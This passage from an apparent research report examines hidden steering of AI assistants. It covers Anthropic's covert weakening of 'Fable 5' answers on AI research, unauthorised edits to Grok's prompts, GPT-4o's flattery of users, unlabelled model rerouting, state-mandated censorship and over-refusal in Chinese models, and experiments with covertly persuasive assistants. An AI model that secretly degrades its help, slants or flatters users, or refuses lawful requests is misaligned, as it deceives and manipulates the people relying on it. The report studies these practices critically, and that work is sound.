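This safeguard was separate from Fable 5's visible filters, which passed flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. In its launch post, Anthropic said the filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The post didn't mention the safeguard for AI development.

Anthropic wrote in the original system card for Fable 5 that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). The model would keep answering under its own name, and Anthropic gave three examples of how it might limit the help. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to strengthen or suppress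 a tendency. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights to change the model's behaviour without retraining all of it.

Anthropic expected "minimal behavioral impact" outside AI development, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Limiting the impact took some work because early prototypes had made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, as Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) acknowledges.

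Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, but gave no figure for individual users. The rate could have been much higher for the organisations concerned. Assuming they received all the weakened answers, the safeguard would have affected 30% of their requests if they sent 0.1% of all traffic, or 3% if they were heavy users who sent 1%.

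Anthropic's stated reason was that Claude could speed up other developers' work on dangerous systems, even if their safeguards were weaker than its own. It admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but it wanted to stop the developers most willing to break those terms. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic later clarified it was mainly worried about foreign adversaries. He adds that terms of service and account bans hardly restrain them.

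Researchers protested on social media within hours of the launch. Nathan Lambert, who builds open-weight models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model which becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". He found the visible filters frustrating but acceptable. He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible filter for AI research too, and suspected that the company was protecting its lead over competitors.

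Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) also quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, who feared that the restriction would hold back scientists who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had said that it was targeting a much narrower set of tasks, such as designing AI chips, but a scientist who got a poor answer could not tell whether the safeguard was responsible.

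Anthropic backed down late on June 10, the day after the launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly switch to Opus 4.8 from that week. On June 11 it replaced the passage in the system card and recorded the change in a changelog. The government's order forced Fable 5 offline on June 12, so the hidden safeguard was in use for a few days at most.

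### What users see when the model switches

Claude's apps now notify the user when the model has changed and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. Software using Fable 5 through the API gets a refusal and a reason, unless its developer has arranged for another model to take over.

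Harmless questions can still trigger visible filters. On June 10, Understanding AI's writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to Opus 4.8, though the same question worked normally by the time the article appeared. The filters also check files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger them.

A notice in Anthropic's apps doesn't help someone who uses Claude through another company's product. A user of Cursor, a programming tool, suspected that Opus 4.8 was writing some of the answers instead of Fable 5 and asked on the company's forum how to tell. The reply, in *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, was that Cursor still labeled such requests as Fable 5 and showed the switch only in the usage or billing breakdown. Cursor logged a request for a proper indicator.

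Even professional testers had to search logs to find out which model had done which task, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch between models in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on a test of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 had refused, and 56% when the testers counted those refusals as failures. A buyer who saw only the higher score would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's correct answers.

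### Edits to Grok's instructions

Grok is an AI advisor made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It also replies publicly to posts on the social network X. In 2025, xAI had to explain three embarrassing changes to Grok's instructions.

In February, about a week after the launch of Grok 3, users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. They could find it because Grok displayed its reasoning and revealed its prompt when asked. xAI reversed the change, and Igor Babuschkin, one of the company's founders, said an employee had made it without approval.

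On May 14, Grok began inserting comments about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed the same day. The next evening, xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change, it said, directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company didn't name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, monitor its answers around the clock and prevent employees from changing the prompt without review.

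In the third incident, in July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. xAI explained four days later that an update had brought back old instructions, which remained active for 16 hours. Under those instructions, Grok was not to worry about offending people and was to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it copied extremists. Someone at xAI had written the instructions, but the company probably didn't intend the result. The February and May edits are better evidence of steering, because each pushed Grok towards a particular treatment of a political subject.

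The February and May edits required only a few people, and colleagues didn't stop either before it reached the public. Users caught the May edit quickly partly because it was badly made. An instruction to mention South Africa only when someone asked about it could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 25, 2025. That weekend, users posted screenshots in which the model praised absurd business ideas and congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. Sam Altman acknowledged on April 27 that the model had become too flattering. That night OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

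OpenAI disclosed the cause in two posts over the next week. During training it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

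Altman mentioned on X that OpenAI had improved the model's personality. OpenAI later admitted that it hadn't properly announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it promised to explain even small changes in future.

Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted ChatGPT to encourage people to stop their medication. This case shows a limit of the safeguards proposed against deliberate steering. Employees had no hidden instruction to report, and an inspector who read the system prompt would have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was visible only in the answers. OpenAI did have a commercial reason to reward answers that people liked, and a provider that trains its model to please users can end up manipulating them without intending to.

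### Rerouted conversations in September 2025

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after protests. In late September, subscribers who had selected GPT-4o noticed that the tone of some replies changed abruptly when they wrote about their feelings. A few inspected the data passing between the app and OpenAI's servers and found the name of a GPT-5 safety model that OpenAI hadn't announced.

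Nick Turley made his statement about safety routing within a few days of the first complaints. OpenAI had announced earlier that month that it would soon send some conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. Subscribers complained that much milder messages were triggering the switch. They also resented having to ask ChatGPT which model was active, since users have no reason to ask unless they already suspect a change.

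OpenAI had a good reason to be careful, because parents had sued it that August over the suicide of their teenage son, who had confided in ChatGPT. A model better at recognising distress could save lives, but OpenAI could have used one and still labelled its replies. Switching someone who had chosen GPT-4o to another model without a label was model substitution, even if the new model gave safer advice.

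### The argument over hidden safeguards

Anthropic justified hiding the Fable 5 safeguard by arguing that users can probe a visible one. If a developer sees a notice each time a filter blocks a request, they can reword the request until the notice stops appearing. To guard against this, the provider has to make the filter broader, which blocks more harmless requests. A hidden safeguard gives no such feedback, so the provider can aim it more narrowly. In the statement reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said that hiding the safeguard had allowed it to release the model quickly with very few false positives.

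Honest users need that feedback too. A student who got deliberately weak advice about training a model might spend days looking for a mistake in their own work, or abandon a good idea. After a refusal, they would at least have known to try another advisor. Under Pettit's theory, any switch takes away an option, and a hidden one also misrepresents what the user is getting.

Secrecy also probably wouldn't have worked well against serious competitors. A large laboratory can run the code that Fable 5 suggests, measure how fast it trains a model and compare it with suggestions from elsewhere, which a student with one subscription usually can't do. The safeguard might therefore have misled students and academics, who weren't its targets, more than the companies that worried Anthropic.

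Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic may legitimately stop competitors from using its model, argues that hiding the safeguard spread suspicion far beyond the requests it affected. If it weakened 0.03% of answers but made people worry about 3%, he would prefer a visible switch to Opus 4.8 that affected 0.3%, since users would know when it happened. He also notes that every AI company inhibits some answers in ways users can't see, mostly through training. That weakens any demand for complete visibility, but it doesn't justify a new safeguard designed to give selected users worse help while appearing to cooperate.

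A provider can make its filters harder to probe without hiding that they blocked a request. Anthropic now charges for some requests that its filters refuse before Claude has written anything, including those about frontier AI development. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards by making it costly to try a thousand wordings. People whose harmless requests trigger the filters pay too, though Anthropic says it charges only in the categories where such mistakes are rarest.

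### Which cases become known

These changes were unusually easy to discover. Grok gave its strange answers in public. GPT-4o flattered huge numbers of people at once, and they could compare screenshots. The subscribers who noticed the routing knew GPT-4o's style well and had a model name from the app's data to support their suspicions. Anthropic had published its plan for Fable 5, so critics didn't have to catch a weakened answer. A provider that slanted a few private answers, in a plausible tone and only for certain people, would leave none of these clues, though statistical tests can sometimes detect a changed model.

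The short delays in these cases are poor evidence that users catch most changes within days, because the average can't include changes that nobody has discovered.

Counting complaints instead could overstate the rate. Goldman notes that developers complained earlier in 2026 after Anthropic quietly changed Claude Code, saying the change made it perform worse. Such complaints can be correct, but a model's answers also vary by chance, and people who have read about hidden safeguards may blame them for ordinary mistakes. After the Fable 5 announcement, Mowshowitz saw many confident claims that the true rate was far above 0.03%. Outsiders could not check these claims.

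The record also makes open companies look worse than secretive ones. Anthropic's hidden safeguard is well documented because Anthropic wrote about it, and the company was punished for what it wrote. A competitor that used the same methods without publishing anything might have no known cases. Other providers could have learned from the episode either not to weaken answers secretly or just to leave the practice out of their system cards.

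## Government rules on what answers may say, and audits of their effect

Providers also change answers to comply with government content mandates. Usually, a law states a general aim, such as protecting national unity, and a regulator or standards body turns this into lists of forbidden content and test questions. The provider runs the tests before launch. If the model fails, the provider can remove texts from the training data, train the model to refuse, add filters or rewrite the system prompt. The user sees only the result, which may be a refusal, an error message or a fluent answer with something missing.

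### China's rules

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have applied since August 15, 2023. Article 4 requires services to "adhere to the core socialist values" and forbids them to incite subversion of state power, according to the translation in Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

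The Measures are not specific enough for an engineer to determine which answers break the rules. A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is much more detailed. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and lists 31 types of risk, including separatism, discrimination, defamation and unreliable medical information. Providers may not train on a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", and they must filter all training data. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.

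An annex suggests how to test refusals. The provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer, some of them about China's political system and history. Testers draw at least 300 from each set. Of the sampled questions, the model should refuse at least 95% from the first set and at most 5% from the second. A model that refused every question about Chinese politics would probably fail, which gives developers a reason to train it to give approved answers instead. The annex also recommends a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

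DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped draft the standard. Its translators at Georgetown University think it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts, because its AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly. But the regulator does put pressure on individual companies. According to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), the regulator reported after a campaign from April to July 2025 that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that another company, 360, had become better at blocking politically sensitive content.

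### Rules in the United States, Europe and India

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the models the US government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. In a memorandum that December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget director explained how agencies should apply the order. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into answers unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them. Agencies must write these principles into new contracts and can end a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation.

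This power is much weaker than China's. It doesn't cover advisors sold only to the public, so a company can avoid it by not selling to the government. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions for applying the principles.

The memorandum could also expose other governments' mandates. Agencies may ask a supplier about its system prompts, the kinds of answers its filters block, and any changes it made to comply with another government's rules. They may ask resellers about filters they have added. But the replies go to the agency, and the minimum disclosures don't include this information. "Neutral" is open to interpretation, so an official could call an accurate but unwelcome answer partisan. A supplier might then change the model for everyone, because maintaining a separate version for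 the government costs money.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Act doesn't require answers to take a particular political position. The ban restricts the provider's power to steer users, though significant harm from a slightly slanted answer would be hard to prove.

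In February 2024, an Indian minister accused Google of breaking the law over Gemini's answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The IT ministry followed in March by advising large platforms to keep their AI from threatening the integrity of elections and to get permission before releasing unreliable models. It dropped the demand for permission two weeks later. Lawyers doubted that the advice was binding.

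### How Chinese models answer

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each 100 times in separate conversations. They drew the topics from events that China had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison, as a Japanese scientist.

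Pan and Xu checked whether Chinese training texts or weaker technology might explain these gaps. The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the Measures took effect. This is weak evidence that the law increased refusals, because it comes from only one model.

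Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, in groups of three that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Each group had one request set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place. When asked in English, four Chinese models (DeepSeek, Doubao, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of the foreign ones and 28.5% of the invented ones. Kimi, for example, offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but wouldn't help with the same petition in China. Four American models refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others, so some caution about China is also common in models made elsewhere.

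The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to mobilise others, compared with 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise others even when the aim was to support the government. Similarly, earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusals between Chinese and foreign settings shrank from 62 percentage points to about 20. The models evaded the question more often, for instance by directing the user to official channels. Evasions made up 23% of answers in Chinese and 2% in English, and an audit that counts only refusals would miss them. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), which audits models that describe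 images, therefore scores refusals separately from answers that promote the government's account.

The US government has run its own tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that this open-weight model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. In an earlier test with different questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with 12% in Chinese and 5% in English, compared with 2% to 3% for American models (TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted" (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). These results point in the same direction as the academic audits, but the US government had an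 interest in the outcome.

### Restrictions in the weights and on the server

A hosted model may refuse because of its weights or because of a filter on the server. Running the same weights elsewhere removes the maker's filter and system prompt. Any restriction that remains probably comes from training, unless the new host has added its own.

DeepSeek built restrictions into the weights of its R1 model. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, studied the version of R1 that anyone can download. They asked it 30 questions on each of 96 subjects that are sensitive in China, and it censored all 30 answers on 66 of them. They also collected about 10,000 English prompts that R1 censored but three other models didn't treat as unsafe. R1 refused outright in 2.7% of these cases and otherwise gave a stock answer praising China or repeating the official position. It censored nearly all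 of the same prompts in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

Other DeepSeek weights were much less restricted. DeepSeek-V3, running on Microsoft's cloud, censored 13% of the 10,000 prompts. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output censored 0.3% or less. (Naseh and colleagues chose the prompts because R1 censored them, so these figures don't describe how the models treat ordinary questions about China.)

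Adding such a restriction takes very little training. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 training examples for a small model, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed, so a buyer who looked only at those scores wouldn't notice the censorship.

Some Chinese providers also filter on the server. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, asked models about companies' annual reports. Moonshot's own API refused 20 questions put to Kimi K2.6, but the model answered all 20 when they reached Moonshot's system through the intermediary NanoGPT. Eight of the questions were about the distiller Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Another six were about Nintendo, and it isn't obvious why those were refused. Since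 Moonshot's system handled both sets of requests with the same model, the refusals probably came from a filter on Moonshot's API.

Other tests detected such filters more directly. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that Moonshot's API blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before its newer model, Kimi K3, could answer. *SeekerGym* (2026) found that Alibaba's cloud service always blocked encyclopedia articles about three Chinese politicians, including the former president Jiang Zemin, when the model was Qwen3-235B. Alibaba has published that model's weights, so another host could run it without the filter. DeepSeek restricted R1 both in the model's weights and with a filter on its API. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that the API answered some sensitive prompts only with the error message "Content Exists Risk".

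Filters can also be inconsistent. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), Moonshot's filter let a request through twice, then blocked the identical request ten times in a row. The researchers therefore counted a text as allowed only if it passed three times in a row. An audit that sends each prompt once could easily miss a filter like this.

Outside China, a filter on a provider's servers affects only people who use that provider, while a restriction in the model's weights is in every copy of the model, including one on a laptop in Brazil.

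### The case for content mandates and the case against

Most countries ban some content, such as child abuse material and incitement to violence, and it is reasonable to apply those laws to AI. Without them, the provider's executives alone would decide what a billion people may ask. Voters didn't choose those executives and can't remove them, but a parliament can debate a rule in public, courts can review it, and voters can replace the politicians who passed it. A government that buys advice may also set conditions for it.

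China justifies its Measures in Article 1 on grounds of national security, the public interest and citizens' rights, according to the translation in Digital Policy Alert's *China*. Much of the standard, such as its rules on personal data and on parents' control over children's use, would be uncontroversial elsewhere. But Chinese voters can't remove the government that wrote the political rules, so the argument from democratic accountability doesn't support those rules.

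The main objection is that a state can control a hosted advisor by pressuring one provider. One change to the provider's filter alters the answers for all its users the same day, whereas a government that wants to control newspapers has to watch hundreds of editors. Competition doesn't solve this when the same regulator oversees every provider, as in China, with its 611 registered services.

Providers may also block more than the government wants, because the penalty for a forbidden answer usually hurts them more than an unnecessary refusal does. Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese models refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. When asked to classify such requests, three of the four models correctly labelled 95% as not trying to organise anyone.

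A mandate is harder to enforce when people run models on their own devices. To address this, China's standard also requires companies that offer models that run on a phone or computer to include keyword filters that update online and to keep safety logs. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them with other software avoids the filters and logs, but the model's training still affects its answers.

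### Why a difference in answers doesn't reveal an order

Pan and Xu warn that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the censorship. Training data can have a similar effect without any order to the provider. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that when researchers questioned GPT-4o and Claude Opus in both English and Chinese, the Chinese answers were more favourable to Beijing. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its advisor in mainland China. A likely reason for the difference between languages is that much of the Chinese text available for training comes from state media or has already been censored.

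Overall refusal rates are even less informative. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models on material from Wikipedia and found refusal rates of 3.9% for GPT-4.1, 1.2% for GPT-5 and about 2.5% for DeepSeek. Comparisons between small groups of models can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found that the gap between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points wider on harmful political requests than on other harmful ones. But assigning the labels "Chinese" and "American" to the eight models at random would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The difference also disappeared without GPT-4o and Gemini. Their test with changed place names is much more convincing, but it can't show why the models treat China differently.

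Similar answers don't rule out an order either, because a government may have put the same pressure on every provider in the audit. A provider could also obey an order about a subject that no auditor tested. Documents can fill some of these gaps. The Chinese regulator's report on its 2025 campaign names Baichuan and describes what the company changed, so an auditor who had saved Baichuan's answers from before April 2025 could compare them with later ones.

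## Experiments on shifting users' opinions

An audit can find slanted answers, but it doesn't measure whether they change readers' minds. To measure that, researchers randomly assign people to a slanted advisor or a normal one and compare their opinions afterwards. In most of these experiments, people spend a few minutes discussing a political question the researchers picked. A provider that wanted to steer the public would have a harder job, because its users bring their own questions, few of which concern politics.

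### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested conditions much closer to a provider's. They built an assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, when people had got used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had an assistant with a secret paragraph in its system prompt. The other two groups kept the normal version, and one of them, with 632 people, also had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that argued with them openly.

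The subject was universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. The secret paragraph instructed the model to argue against the user's opinion from before the experiment. The model was to do this only when a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, by adding a sentence or two about basic income at most once per conversation. This was much subtler than the edit that made Grok bring up South Africa in unrelated replies.

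Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and many everyday subjects lead to it. They expected the assistant to raise it with nearly everyone in the group, but after five weeks it had done so with only a third. They then added an economics story and some suggested questions about money to the home screen of all three groups, and the share reached 60% by the end of the experiment. Even so, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

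The slanted assistant shifted opinions in the direction it argued by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers differ), or 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale. The researchers also treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as an imaginary referendum, counting undecided people as votes against. Eight weeks of covert arguments moved this vote by 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21.

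The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero, slightly negative or almost four times as large. On the full scale, the interval starts at almost exactly zero, and the result counts as statistically significant because the researchers had preregistered a one-sided test, meaning a test only for movement in the expected direction. The researchers detected no effect in any of their weekly surveys. The interval for the open conversation is 17 to 25 points, so there is little doubt that it worked far better.

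Users did notice something, as the group with the slanted assistant rated it higher on five-point scales than the control group rated theirs, by 0.13 points for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points for bias. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These averages could come from a few people who clearly noticed the slant or from many who were vaguely suspicious, so they give only a rough idea of the chance of detection. The group sent about as many messages as the others, but participants earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, so paying customers would have less reason to stay.

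### Conversations in which the model sets out to persuade

Conversations with a model often shift people's opinions by a large amount. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about political issues, 707 in all. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average persuasive condition shifted people's agreement with a political statement by 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. People who talked to GPT-4o had kept roughly 40% of their shift a month later.

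Post-training, the training developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text, considerably affected how persuasive the models were. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the user most, then sent that reply. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two open-weight Llama models. OpenAI's own post-training had a bigger effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers thought the two were the same size. A provider could therefore make its advisor more persuasive in a routine update without intending to.

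Models told to use facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the instructions, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the arguments to the user added only 0.4 points. This suggests that a provider's stored memories might help it persuade users less than people fear. But the models had only some survey answers and demographic details, far less information than years of conversations would contain.

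The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people's opinions by 15.9 points. In fact-checking, 30% of its claims were rated inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition. The errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared newer models with real campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people. The first measured support for letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges offer residents. A conversation with a model raised support by 20 percentage points, and a campaign video of up to a minute raised it by 13.5. Claude models persuaded people most and Grok least. Telling models to rely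 on information didn't make them more persuasive overall. It cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 3. The link between facts and persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues found therefore doesn't hold for every model.

A model can also persuade people when its instructions are hidden. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, gave 1,523 Americans what looked like an ordinary chat box and three minutes to discuss proposals on guns, immigration, policing or taxes. Models secretly instructed to argue one side shifted opinions 10.6 percentage points more than unsteered models, which had no detectable effect even though the researchers had chosen the most liberal and most conservative ones on each subject. An earlier experiment, *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), found that neutral voters moved further when a model's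 answers leaned more towards Joe Biden, but this was a correlation. Aldahoul and colleagues assigned the models' leanings at random, so their result is better evidence that deliberate steering shifts opinions more than unintended bias does.

### Earlier work on search results and writing tools

In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published experiments on what they called the search engine manipulation effect. Participants looked up election candidates on a mock search engine that put pages favouring one candidate at the top. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* describes five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India, in which biased results shifted the preferences of 20% to 80% of undecided voters.

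This research usually reports the growth in a candidate's support relative to its starting level, which makes the effect look larger. If a candidate goes from 50 supporters in 100 to 72, the reported shift is 44%, although only 22 people in 100 have moved. The American participants were also choosing between candidates in an Australian election, and most knew little about them. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* tested something closer to an AI advisor by adding a box with a single biased answer above the biased results. In its first experiment, the shift was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

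Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, using GPT-3 with a hidden instruction to favour one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media called it good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Only 10% of writers noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced when the assistant agreed with them, and 30% noticed when it disagreed.

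In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans played a mayor dividing a budget, with advice from a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised that of veterans' services by 5.5. The study was small and used an old model, but participants could ask whatever they liked, and almost half of those with a liberal or conservative version failed to identify it as biased.

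### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Who raised the subject | How the model argued | Shift towards its side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, eight weeks | Usually the assistant, in passing | Covertly | 0.03 standard deviations; 1 point in an imaginary vote |
| Velez and colleagues, social media test | Users, for payment | Covertly | 0.17 standard deviations |
| Jakesch and colleagues | The researchers | Covertly | About 0.2 standard deviations |
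| Aldahoul and colleagues | The researchers | Covertly | 11 points in support, compared with unsteered models |
| Velez and colleagues, one conversation | The researchers | Openly | 0.36 standard deviations; 21 points in an imaginary vote |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | The researchers | Openly | 9 points on a 100-point scale |
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | The researchers | Openly | 14 or 20 points in support, depending on the issue |

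Some of the variation comes from the units. The open conversation that moved the imaginary vote by 21 points moved people about half a point on the five-point scale, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found. Counting votes magnifies the effect because someone who goes from "neither" to "somewhat support" counts as a whole new supporter.

The tenfold gap between covert and open persuasion in the eight-week experiment needs another explanation, because both figures use the same scale. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. The secret instruction raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an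 effect of about 0.07 on those who received the argument because of the instruction. Low exposure therefore explains a factor of two in the gap and leaves a factor of five unexplained.

Much of the rest is probably because users read less about basic income in the covert conversations. The sentences that named it came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People who were asking about a tax form may also have skipped a remark about basic income, whereas in the open conversation there was no other subject. The effect probably also faded before the final survey. It was 0.10 standard deviations among users whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within 24 hours of that survey, and 0.06 among those with an opening within a week, although these groups weren't random.

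More frequent exposure didn't seem to shift opinions more. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no further. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* argues that repeated exposure to similarly biased online content can produce increasingly large shifts. Perhaps that effect requires stronger content than a couple of sentences at the end of an answer.

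Before the eight-week experiment, Velez and colleagues had paid users to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, a secret instruction made the assistant stress social media's benefits for mental health and slant its web searches the same way. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as eight weeks of remarks about basic income, so secrecy itself wasn't the main obstacle. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was no longer distinguishable from zero after nine.

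A provider may therefore struggle to spread an idea that its users aren't asking about, but have more influence on subjects they raise themselves. Few of their questions are about voting. An Anthropic analysis that Velez and colleagues cite found that elections came up in 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and requests for advice on whom to vote for in about 0.01%. Even at that rate, a billion conversations would include about 100,000 such requests. Health comes up far more often, and someone who asks about sleeping pills has already raised the subject. None of these experiments tested slanted medical advice, though others have tested steering users towards purchases.

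### One point across 100 million users

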